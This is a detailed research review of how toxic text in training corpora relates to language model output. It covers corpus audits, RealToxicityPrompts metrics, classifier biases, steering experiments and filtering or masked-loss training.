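Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search index of a whole collection of text rather than sampling from it. The collection was the German, French, Italian and Swiss German text that a Swiss project had filtered for its own language model, about 1.5 terabytes in all. Searches for exact words from lists of slurs and insults returned an average of about 5,300 hits per term in German, 4,500 in French and 5,300 in Italian. These counts show that the words are present, but not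 what proportion of the text is abusive.

The top results for one German phrase, "halt die Fresse" (roughly "shut your face"), included examples from a translation site, a page from a parody encyclopedia and an advertisement for a mug. A count based on words would include all three as abuse, although the advertisement was not abusive and the parody page is arguably evidence of humour.

### A larger collection and a gentler one

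*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared two LAION collections of images and captions, and reported that a hate-speech classifier flagged a larger share of captions in the bigger one. The classifier flagged 0.298% of the 3.2 million captions checked from the collection of 400 million pairs, and 0.344% of the 12.8 million checked from the collection of 2 billion.

The team describes this as a rise of 12%, a cautious estimate that allows for sampling error. That is about 5 extra captions in every 10,000. Size may not be the cause, because the larger collection also had a looser requirement for how well a caption must match its image, and the researchers suggest that this could have let in worse text. Still, their result shows that collecting more text doesn't automatically reduce the hateful share. They also found that removing explicit images left hateful captions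 behind, some of them attached to inoffensive pictures.

Choosing wholesome sources doesn't remove all toxic text either. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by age 13. Its standard collection includes speech to children, children's stories, simple encyclopedia articles, everyday conversations and film subtitles. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran two classifiers on this collection and labelled 3.12% of its sentences toxic and 0.55% hateful. The rates were 0.95% and 0.34% in their reconstruction of the books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT, an early Google model.

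They then read 200 of the flagged sentences and judged the vast majority to be toxic. Their examples include a racial slur and a crude sexual remark, but also a mild line about not wanting to "look like morons". Film subtitles are a likely source, since characters insult each other, and the conversations between adults may be another. The competition's organisers acknowledged the finding in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) and released a detoxified version of the collection.

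### Comparing toxic text with subtler traits

A small percentage can still be a large amount of text. If 0.5% of a 5.9-trillion-token collection were toxic, it would contain about 30 billion toxic tokens, hundreds of times the size of the entire BabyLM collection. No audit suggests that a large model lacks examples of insults or explicit scenes.

An audit describes the training text before any learning takes place, so it can't show that a model learns insults more readily than irony. Showing that a model amplifies toxicity would also require a matching count of its output. The low percentages do count against the simple explanation that models pick up toxicity first because most of their training text is toxic.

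To test whether frequency explains the difference, researchers would need to know how common the subtler traits are, and nobody has published a comparable count of irony, tact or dry humour. If 5% of web pages contained a dry joke and 2% contained an insult, a model that produced insults more readily would do so despite fewer examples in its training text. If the figures were reversed, frequency alone might explain the difference.

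Trhlik and colleagues came closest when they counted words associated with six emotions. The BabyLM collection had somewhat more words for joy and surprise than the BERT text did. This method can find "wonderful" and "delighted", but it would miss the burnt-roast joke. To count such remarks, a reader or a very good model would need access to the whole situation.

Preparing the training text can remove the context of a remark. Dolma's developers discarded Reddit comments shorter than 500 characters, which would exclude most one-line jokes and insults. They also made each remaining comment a separate document, because test models trained on that format scored better. A sarcastic Reddit reply therefore appears without the post it was mocking, and a model trained on it may be unable to detect the sarcasm.

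## What prompting experiments measure and what the scores miss

In most research on toxic output, researchers give a model the first half of a sentence, let it write the rest, and have an automatic classifier score the result. In the best-known result, GPT-2 wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts for about half of all innocuous openings. On a single attempt, it did so only about 4% of the time.

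### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts by splitting the web pages in OpenWebText into sentences and scoring each one for toxicity with Perspective API. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so the team took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scoring scale. They then cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half. The first half, about 12 tokens on average, became a prompt, and the second half showed how a person had finished the sentence. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more, which the team counted as toxic, and about 77,000 scored less.

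A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective API scores them. Researchers report two numbers. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Suppose a model is given two prompts. Its continuations of the first all score 0.2, and its continuations of the second all score 0.1 except for one that scores 0.7. The expected maximum toxicity is 0.45 and the toxicity probability is 50%, although only one of the 50 continuations was toxic.

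The smallest version of GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts and 88% on toxic ones. GPT-3, which is over a thousand times larger, had almost the same results, 50% and 87%. For both models, the expected maximum toxicity was about 0.5 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones. For 1,225 prompts, each of the five models in the study produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, like "full of".

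Prompting can make a model that seldom writes toxic text unprompted almost as toxic as one that writes it more often. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested a DeepMind model trained on C4, which has a much smaller share of toxic documents than GPT-2's training text. Without a prompt, the model produced toxic text about half as often as GPT-2 did. With prompts, its toxicity probabilities were 44% and 87%, almost as high as GPT-2's.

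*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on seven open models released between 2022 and 2024. "Instruct" marks the post-trained models.

| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom 7B | 95.6% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 98.4% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 2.6% |
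| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 87.0% | 5.9% |

These percentages seem to be the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. The paper describes them as average toxicity scores, but they can't be, because Mistral 7B's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts was 0.86 and an average can't exceed the maximum.

The 20% rate on innocuous prompts is much lower than GPT-2's 48%, but the difference doesn't show that models became less toxic on such prompts after 2020. The newer prompts came from DecodingTrust, a later benchmark with its own selection, and Perspective API had changed in the meantime. Comparisons within the table are safer. Post-training cut Llama's toxicity rate on non-toxic prompts by almost nine-tenths, but the model still produced toxic text in response to toxic prompts more than half the time.

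Prompts can bring out politeness as well. DeepMind's researchers gave Gopher a written description of a "respectful, polite, and inclusive" assistant and then asked it toxic questions. *Scaling Language Models* reports that the larger versions were, if anything, slightly less toxic than the small ones, except on the most toxic questions. Without the description, the larger versions matched the toxicity of their prompts more closely than the small ones did. The researchers suggest that larger models take better account of the prompt, including an instruction to be polite. This counts against the idea that toxicity is uniquely easy to elicit, although open politeness is much simpler than tact. The politeness was also fragile, since prompts written by another copy of Gopher got the assistant to insult the user.

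### Why rare events look common

If a model writes something toxic with probability p on each attempt, its chance of doing so at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic output is 22% in 25 attempts and 63% in 100. A person who was rude in one sentence out of every hundred would also have a "toxicity probability" of 22% over 25 sentences.

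Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, had the smallest GPT-2 write one continuation per prompt. They report that 4.2% of its continuations of non-toxic prompts scored 0.5 or more. This is compatible with the original 48%, though the comparison is rough because they used only some of the prompts and a later version of Perspective API. For example, if half the prompts had an 8.2% chance of a toxic continuation on each attempt and the other half had 0.2%, the average would be 4.2% per attempt, and 47% of the prompts would get at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

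The worst-of-25 figure is useful to a company whose chatbot writes millions of replies a day, because even rare insults will reach somebody. To find out whether models write more toxic text than people do, researchers need the rate per attempt and a human rate for comparison.

The human-written continuations in RealToxicityPrompts don't show how often ordinary writers would continue a prompt with something toxic. The dataset draws half of its sentences from the upper half of the toxicity scale, so if one of these begins innocuously, its second half is probably toxic. *GLaM* notes that this makes human continuations of innocuous prompts look unusually toxic. A model could therefore be considerably more toxic than ordinary writers and still compare well with the continuations in the dataset.

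### Testing for amplification

A test of amplification should avoid prompts, since researchers can raise or lower the result by choosing them. Gehman and colleagues therefore also had models write from nothing but a marker for the start of a text. For GPT-2, at least one attempt in 25 was toxic 33% of the time. Solving

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.33

gives p = 1 − 0.67^(1/25), or about 1.6% per attempt. The same classifier with the same cut-off had labelled 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text as toxic. Someone who picked 25 of those documents at random would find at least one toxic document 67% of the time, twice GPT-2's figure.

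The same calculation works for a larger version of GPT-2 and for the model Welbl and colleagues trained on C4.

| Model | At least one toxic text in 25 attempts | Toxic texts per attempt | Toxic documents in training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 33% | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 medium | 45% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| DeepMind model trained on C4 | 16% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Both versions of GPT-2 have ratios well below 1, and the model trained on C4 has a ratio only slightly above 1. The model trained on the cleaner collection also wrote less toxic text. GPT-1, an older OpenAI model trained on about 7,000 books, was more toxic than GPT-2 when it wrote without a prompt. Gehman and colleagues found high levels of toxicity in a sample of sentences from those books.

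However, the calculation compares snippets of 20 tokens with whole documents. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective API scores only the first 501 characters of a text. If it did so in 2020, the 4.3% describes openings of roughly 100 tokens, or five snippets. If one toxic snippet is enough to make an opening toxic and toxic snippets are scattered at random, the rate per snippet would be only 0.9% (1 − 0.957^(1/5)), and GPT-2's 1.6% would be almost double that. If toxic documents are toxic throughout, the rate per snippet is close to 4.3% and GPT-2's ratio stays at about 0.4. Real documents probably fall between these extremes, so the calculation can't rule out some amplification.

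Short snippets also cause false positives. Welbl and colleagues noticed that stopping after 20 tokens can leave a word fragment such as "ass", which the classifier may count as toxic. This raises the model's toxicity rate but not the rate for its training text. They repeated the test with longer samples that ended on complete sentences and got broadly similar results.

DeepMind's finding that Gopher was slightly less toxic than its training text is more convincing, because DeepMind compared short passages of the model's output with short passages of the training text. Together, the results give little support to the claim that base models amplify toxicity when they write unprompted.

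Toxicity can build up when models learn from their own output. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), researchers trained a model to complete sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, then repeatedly retrained it on a growing collection of examples. The model had written four-fifths of the examples added each round. The share of toxic outputs could rise over successive rounds. The outputs were much more stable with nucleus sampling than with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This kind of amplification depends on feeding a model's text back into training.

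### What the classifier gets wrong

Perspective API relies heavily on swearwords and slurs, but a list of such words can't replace it. When Gehman and colleagues blocked GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of profanity and slurs, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 48% to 43%. Most of the prompts that had led to toxic text still led to it without the listed words.

Some false alarms come from words for groups of people. After Welbl and colleagues trained a model on heavily filtered text, 30% of its continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". They also asked people to rate high-scoring continuations from several models. When the team had applied its strongest measures against toxicity, raters judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The scores were more useful for the unfiltered model, where raters were more likely to call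 higher-scoring text toxic. When a model produces little toxic text, false alarms make up a larger share of the text that is flagged.

Welbl and colleagues tested the classifier for bias against African American English by prompting their unfiltered model with tweets in that dialect and with tweets in English more typical of white Americans. The toxicity probability was 72% for the first group and 59% for the second. Human raters saw almost no difference, with average toxicity ratings of 0.11 and 0.10, so the 13-point gap seems to be mostly the classifier's error. That error can also harm speakers of the dialect when developers filter text by these scores.

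In other languages, the classifier can score abuse too low. Hartmann and colleagues mention an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, although the same insult scored 0.97 in English. The classifier also misses implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or open threats, because recognising it takes background knowledge. And it doesn't account for who is speaking to whom, so the same words get the same score in a friendly joke between teammates as in an attack on a stranger.

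False alarms can hide amplification even when researchers score the training text and the model's output with the same classifier. The detector in the earlier example catches 80% of toxic text and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, so it flags about 1.24% of a collection in which 0.3% is toxic. If 0.6% of a model's output is toxic, the true ratio is 2, but the detector flags 1.47% of the output and the measured ratio is only about 1.2. This makes the ratios near or below 1 for GPT-2 and Gopher less conclusive.

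Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic, so a score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that half of all readers would object. In a collection like that one, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that a comment is toxic. If only 2% of a collection is toxic, the odds fall to 9 × (2 ÷ 98) by Bayes' rule, a probability of about 16%.

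Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without always announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study in which other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed in the other direction, which cut the number of toxic prompts by about half. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 models in a widely used toxicity ranking. A model could therefore appear to improve between 2020 and 2026 even if its output stayed the same.

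### ToxiGen and polite-sounding hate

ToxiGen is a set of 274,000 statements about minority groups, some hateful and some harmless, built to test for hate that classifiers tend to miss. As Dan and colleagues note, the statements are machine-generated; GPT-3 wrote them, and the hateful ones generally avoid slurs and swearing. A typical one presents a stereotype as fact, for instance that most members of some group are poor because they "don't value education".

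The use of GPT-3 to build ToxiGen shows that, with suitable prompts, a model from 2020 could produce subtle contempt in bulk, even though such contempt lacks the distinctive words that make insults easy to learn and recognise. Indirect expression alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from reproducing a trait. However, a stereotype fits in one sentence and needs less context than the burnt-roast joke.

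*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used ToxiGen prompts as a stress test for four post-trained models, three versions of Llama and one of Qwen. Between 34% and 40% of their replies were toxic, far above the rates for post-trained models on innocuous prompts. But ToxiGen prompts invite hateful replies, so the result shows how the models respond to provocation and is little evidence of how often they insult people in ordinary use.

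Surana and colleagues tested a method that steers GPT-2 away from toxic text by comparing the predictions of two other models, one trained on toxic comments and one on harmless ones. With this method, none of GPT-2's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API, while 1.5% of its continuations of ToxiGen prompts did. The researchers conclude that the method handles explicit toxicity better than implicit hate. The true gap may be larger, because Perspective API often misses implicit hate.

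### Language models as judges

Researchers need a replacement for Perspective API before it closes at the end of December. Jigsaw stopped taking requests from new users after February 2026 and isn't directly helping users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study the API and found that 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training text. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) still used it to score how models that reason step by step respond to 1,200 toxic prompts.

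Perspective's closure makes amplification harder to test, because a test must use the same classifier on the training text and the output. After December, nobody will be able to score a new model's output with Perspective, which produced the older corpus figures. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing snippets, so researchers can at least check how closely a new classifier agrees with it.

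One replacement is Detoxify, a free, downloadable classifier. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) used it to score 20-token continuations of the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. Detoxify's developers trained it on comments from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. They warn in its documentation that it marks profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent.

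Researchers can also ask a language model to judge text. In *OPT* (2022), Zhang, Roller and colleagues at Meta tested whether GPT-3 and their own model, OPT, could recognise racist and sexist statements. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a classifier that finds every hateful statement and raises no false alarms. Given a few examples and a choice of "yes" or "no", GPT-3 scored 0.35. When it could also answer "neither", it scored 0.67. OPT scored higher, at 0.76 and 0.81, and the team suggests this may be because it had learned from unmoderated social media discussions. GPT-3's results show how much a model's accuracy as a judge can depend on how researchers put the question.

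A recent, more capable model that reads the whole conversation could recognise sarcasm or a friendly insult that a sentence classifier would miss, but its judgments still need to be checked against people's. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaced Perspective API with Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, partly to avoid depending on a service that might change. But Claude Haiku is also a commercial service, which Anthropic can change or withdraw. It was also one of the four models tested, so it graded its own answers.

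### How researchers measure sexual content

Few researchers report Perspective API's scores for sexually explicit and flirtatious text. Hartmann and colleagues note that later work usually keeps only the general toxicity score. Gehman and colleagues published the share of sexual documents in two training collections but no matching figure for the models' output, so the amplification calculation can't be repeated for sexual content.

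*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* reports scores for sexual content in model output. After toxic prompts, the base models scored higher for sexually explicit and flirtatious text than for threats or attacks on identity. After non-toxic prompts, the average score for sexually explicit text was below 0.1, although most models still produced some flirtatious text. When the researchers read the most explicit continuations, they found that the prompts had been explicit too. For example, one prompt described a sex scene in crude terms, and the continuation did the same.

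This supports the view that explicit prompts easily elicit explicit text. It can't show how readily models write about sex in general, because the prompts were chosen for toxicity. A tender love scene without vulgar words might never appear in such a test. The study also counts explicit writing as toxic even when a reader would have wanted it.

### The detectability objection

Models may seem to reproduce crude text more readily only because it is easier to notice. An insult stands out in a 20-token snippet, and a classifier can count millions of insults in a few days. Tact and irony have no standard score, and a snippet that short rarely includes enough context for anyone to judge them. A model could therefore make dry remarks often without any of them appearing in the results.

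Suppose a model writes 60 convincing insults and 60 convincing dry remarks. If readers recognise 95% of the insults but only 40% of the dry remarks, they would count 57 insults and 24 dry remarks. They would conclude that the model is more than twice as good at insults, when it is equally good at both.

Researchers have tested whether models can recognise subtle traits, which is easier to score than whether they can express them in writing. On multiple-choice tests in 2021, Gopher answered 83% of the questions correctly on dark humour, 70% on irony and 48% on sarcasm. *Scaling Language Models* also reports that Gopher could tell toxic comments from harmless ones moderately well. These results don't show whether Gopher could write a good ironic sentence, since a reader can understand a joke without being able to write one.

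The objection applies much less to tests of amplification, which compare insults with insults. It matters most for claims that toxicity is learned sooner or elicited more easily than subtler traits, but even there it doesn't explain every result. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' study of Olmo 3, the scoring model's errors on humour seem too few to explain why none of the earliest attempts at humour passed.

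Poor detection can also make models look less toxic than they are. Classifiers miss condescension and polite-sounding hate for much the same reasons they miss irony, so the published rates mostly measure open toxicity. Toxicity researchers don't count gushing praise, so a model could amplify it tenfold without affecting their results.

Some traits are harder to recognise than others, and researchers could correct for this by first testing their judges on human writing. If the judges recognise 95% of people's insults and 40% of their dry remarks, and then count 57 insults and 24 dry remarks in a model's output, dividing each count by its recognition rate gives an estimate of 60 for both. The correction assumes that a model's dry remarks are as easy to recognise as a person's. The judges would also need to see enough of the conversation to understand the joke.

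## Experiments that add toxic text to training or remove it

Existing models differ in size, design and age as well as in their training text, so comparing them can't show whether toxic text makes a model toxic. A researcher can test this by changing only a model's training text and measuring its output again. Gehman and colleagues did so in 2020 with the small version of GPT-2. They trained one copy further on toxic documents from OpenWebText and another on non-toxic ones, using about 150,000 documents, or roughly 2% of the collection. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 attempts was toxic.

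| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| After more training on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| After more training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |

These figures imply that, without a prompt, about 1.6% of the original model's attempts were toxic, compared with about 10% after training on toxic text and 0.4% after training on clean text. The toxic documents raised the rate about sixfold, and the clean ones cut it to about a quarter. A modest amount of text therefore changed the rate substantially in either direction, which doesn't suggest that toxicity is much easier to learn than to unlearn. Even the copy trained on toxic documents wrote something toxic in only one attempt in ten, probably because most sentences in a toxic document are harmless.

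The copy trained on clean text still produced at least one toxic continuation for 59% of toxic prompts. It may have kept what GPT-2 had learned from its original training text, or matched the style of the prompt, as language models generally do.

Labelling the training text had much less effect than changing the text. The team also trained a copy of the model on documents labelled as toxic or non-toxic, then put the non-toxic label before each prompt. When there was no other prompt, the chance of a toxic output fell only from 33% to 26%.

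### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

GPT-2 had already learned from toxic text before Gehman and colleagues began their experiments. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* avoided this problem by training models from scratch. The researchers used the design of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and trained each version on the same 20.1 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, varying their share of the training data across versions from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. Because the amount of C4 stayed the same, no version could do worse merely from seeing less of it. The researchers trained every version twice, with different random starting values.

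They treated C4 as almost entirely clean and 4chan as almost entirely toxic. Both are approximations, since Mendu and colleagues labelled 2.1% of C4's pages harmful, and some 4chan posts are presumably harmless.

Before the models were detoxified, their toxicity rose with the share of 4chan posts in the training data, up to 20%. On ToxiGen prompts, the model trained without 4chan posts scored 41.4 out of 100 for toxicity, and the one trained with 10% scored 49.5. On RealToxicityPrompts, the scores were 31.2 and 46.1. General knowledge hardly changed. On a multiple-choice test where guessing would get 25% right, the model trained without 4chan posts scored 31.2%, and the one trained with 20% scored 32.8%.

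The added posts also made the models better at recognising toxicity. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using the activations of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. With 25% 4chan posts, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average, but more heads reached high accuracy, and those heads are the most useful for steering.

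### Superposition and entanglement

The researchers expected toxic text to help because of superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. In two dimensions, as on a sheet of paper, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. If a model has to store toxicity, medicine and cookery in that space, some of their directions must overlap.

Three arrows of equal length from the centre of a sheet of paper can represent toxicity, medicine and cookery. The overlap between two arrows is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for arrows at right angles and 1 for arrows along the same line. If the arrows are evenly spaced, they are 120° apart and each pair has an overlap of 0.5. Moving the model's activations one unit against the toxicity arrow then also moves them half a unit along each of the other two.

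The study defines the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Here vᵢ is the arrow for concept i, with length 1. The three evenly spaced arrows each have an entanglement of 0.5. Suppose instead that toxicity points straight up, while medicine and cookery both point right, one 10° above the horizontal and the other 10° below it. The entanglement of toxicity drops to 0.17 (the cosine of 80°), so a researcher can reduce toxicity with little effect on the other two. But medicine and cookery then have an entanglement of 0.94 and are hard to tell apart, so giving one concept a clearer direction can make the others overlap more.

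To see whether more examples produce a clearer direction, the researchers trained a tiny transformer with four dimensions on 12 artificial sequences. They made one group of sequences scarce and then gradually increased its share of the training data. Its entanglement fell sharply, towards the average of about 0.8 for the other sequences. (With 12 concepts in four dimensions, the lowest possible average is 0.43.)

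By analogy, a model trained mostly on clean text might store toxicity in a direction that overlaps heavily with common, harmless concepts. This fits the finding by Merullo and colleagues that models form tidier representations of facts that occur often. The team that added the 4chan posts didn't measure how entangled toxicity was with other concepts in Olmo-1B itself. The evidence there is indirect and comes from the more accurate probes and a check of the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction. About 6 of those tokens were toxic words in the model trained on C4 alone, compared with 11 in the one trained with 4chan posts.

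### Whether toxic training makes a model easier to detoxify

The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads, at three strengths. They also measured the loss on ordinary web text to check whether steering made the models worse at predicting language in general.

| Training text and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
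| C4 only, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic than the one trained on C4 alone, but with weak steering its ToxiGen score was less than half the C4 model's. The toxicity of the steered models was lowest with 10% 4chan posts and rose with larger shares, though it stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

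Strong steering raised the loss of the model trained with 4chan posts from 2.62 to 3.23, which means it typically gave the right token only 54% as much probability as before (e^−0.61). The same setting raised the C4 model's loss by only 0.28, so it's fairer to compare the models at similar losses than at the same steering strength. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model both gave a loss of nearly 2.9. At these settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3 against 13.3. The 4chan model's advantage on both benchmarks holds only for gentler steering.

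A written instruction to be respectful also worked better on the model trained with 4chan posts. On RealToxicityPrompts, it cut that model's toxicity score from 46.1 to 24.8 but left the C4 model's at about 31. This is evidence that a model needs some toxic text in its training data to follow an instruction to avoid toxicity.

The results for ordinary post-training depended on the method. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. After this training, the C4 model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model trained with 10% 4chan posts scored 27.5 and 13.0. Both models had almost the same loss. After supervised fine-tuning, which uses only example answers, their ToxiGen scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6.

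The team also used an automated attack to search for prompts that would make the models produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 test cases for the C4 model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the two steered models is 15 cases, which could be due to chance.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* overstates its results by calling them a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter out toxic text. Its models trained on less than half a percent as many tokens as Olmo 3 did in its main stage of pretraining. A dataset as large as Olmo 3's could contain tens of billions of toxic tokens even after filtering, so a model trained on it might already have a clear direction for toxicity and gain little from more toxic text.

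All the added toxic text also came from 4chan, which has its own slang, so the models may have learned to recognise the forum's style as well as toxicity in general. The large improvement on ToxiGen is some evidence against this, because many of ToxiGen's hateful statements are politely worded and don't resemble forum posts. But the team scored the replies with Perspective API, which often misses politely worded hate.

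### Filtering toxic documents before training

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of removing toxic documents from training data. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, they trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. For the toxicity tests, they took a version of C4 that had not been through the usual filter for banned words, scored whole documents with Perspective API, and removed those above a chosen threshold.

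| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Change in recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | – |
| Toxicity score above 0.95 | 97.7% | 84.3 | 41.9 | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3 | 34.8 | −1.6% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2 | 30.0 | −1.8% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0 | 19.8 | −5.2% |
| Below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92.2% | 87.8 | 49.6 | +1.4% |

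The middle columns show how toxic the models' continuations were. Removing the most toxic 2.3% of the text made almost no difference, while the strictest filter cut toxicity on non-toxic prompts by more than half. Most of the reduction came from removing documents with moderate toxicity scores, which could include a long novel or news page with a few insults. Removing only the worst pages therefore leaves much of the source of the toxicity in place.

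Even with the strictest filter, the model scored 55.0 on toxic prompts. This is close to the 59% that Gehman and colleagues found after training GPT-2 further on clean text, although the models and training text differed. The result suggests that a model can match the toxicity of a prompt even if its developers filtered the training text from the start. But the filtered text still contained some toxicity, because a document with a low overall score can include a toxic sentence.

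Filtering out toxic text reduced models' ability to recognize toxicity more on some tests than on others. When Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model to detect toxicity, the strictest filter reduced accuracy on ToxiGen by only about one point. The largest drop, from 84.2 to 75.6, was on a collection of hateful statements that people had written to fool classifiers. Removing the least toxic text improved recognition on every test but made the models' own writing more toxic.

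When the researchers filtered for quality by removing the pages that least resembled Wikipedia and books, the models answered questions better but also wrote more toxic text. Removing the pages that resembled them most also raised toxicity. Books are probably one reason for the first result, because they scored highly for quality but contained more profane and sexual language than other sources. In a separate collection called the Pile, removing books, about 7% of the text, cut toxic output by about 6%. Removing chat logs, subtitles, emails and similar material had almost no effect, but these made up only about 1% of the text.

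The team trained the models only once for each setting because of the cost, so differences of a point or two in the table could be random. Stricter filters also left less text to train on, which may explain why the models became about 3% worse at answering questions after the strictest filter. The 4chan experiment avoided this problem by keeping its clean text constant.

### Training a model to read toxic text without writing it

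Filtering toxic text out of training data removes both examples a model could imitate and context for the words that follow. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, separated these two roles by changing the loss. Suppose someone in a forum thread writes an insult and a moderator replies that the comment broke the rules. Ordinary training penalises the model for failing to predict either message. Their masked version sets the penalty for toxic tokens to zero but keeps them as context, so that the model learns to predict the moderator's reply from the insult without learning to produce the insult.

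A stricter version penalises the model for assigning probability p to a toxic token. The penalty is −ln(1 − p), which is about 0.36 for a probability of 0.30 and about 0.01 for a probability of 0.01.

The researchers started with a copy of OLMo 1B from near the end of its pretraining and repeated training on the last 4 billion tokens. They replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that Dolma's toxicity filter had rejected. These documents contained 212 million tokens, of which a classifier rated 34 million as definitely toxic and 81 million as possibly toxic. The researchers trained one model on all of this text in the ordinary way, others with the altered losses, and another on only the harmless sentences.

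The model trained with the ordinary loss wrote far more toxic text than the others. The models trained with the two altered losses were also better than it at recognising toxic comments. Adding only harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition. The pattern persisted after fine-tuning on example answers.

This comparison identifies the cause more precisely than filtering does, because the models saw the same toxic documents but differed in whether training encouraged them to predict the toxic words. That difference largely determined how much toxic text they wrote. In shorter runs, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. More toxic text improved the models' recognition of toxicity with both the ordinary loss and the masked loss, which doesn't train them to predict toxic words, but toxic output rose much less with the masked loss.

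The stricter version made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit comments than the masked version did, perhaps because the penalty also discouraged the forum's general style. Neither version would be easy to apply to a trait like condescension, which may not be present in any particular word.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also worked on individual tokens, but to remove medical knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and either masked the loss on medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. With replacement, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to reducing computing power about thirtyfold.

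Those figures probably don't carry over to toxicity. Removing words such as "catheter" leaves a model with little medical text to learn from, but hostile people use mostly ordinary words. If "People like you always have an excuse" were removed from the training data, every word in it would still appear elsewhere. Rathi and Radford use this difference to explain why their models learned to refuse medical questions more reliably after token filtering, whereas earlier researchers had found that filtering toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity.

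### Rewriting toxic text

Developers can also keep a toxic passage's information while changing its wording. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rephrasing harmful web pages and adding an explanation of the harm, so that historical or scientific facts aren't lost.

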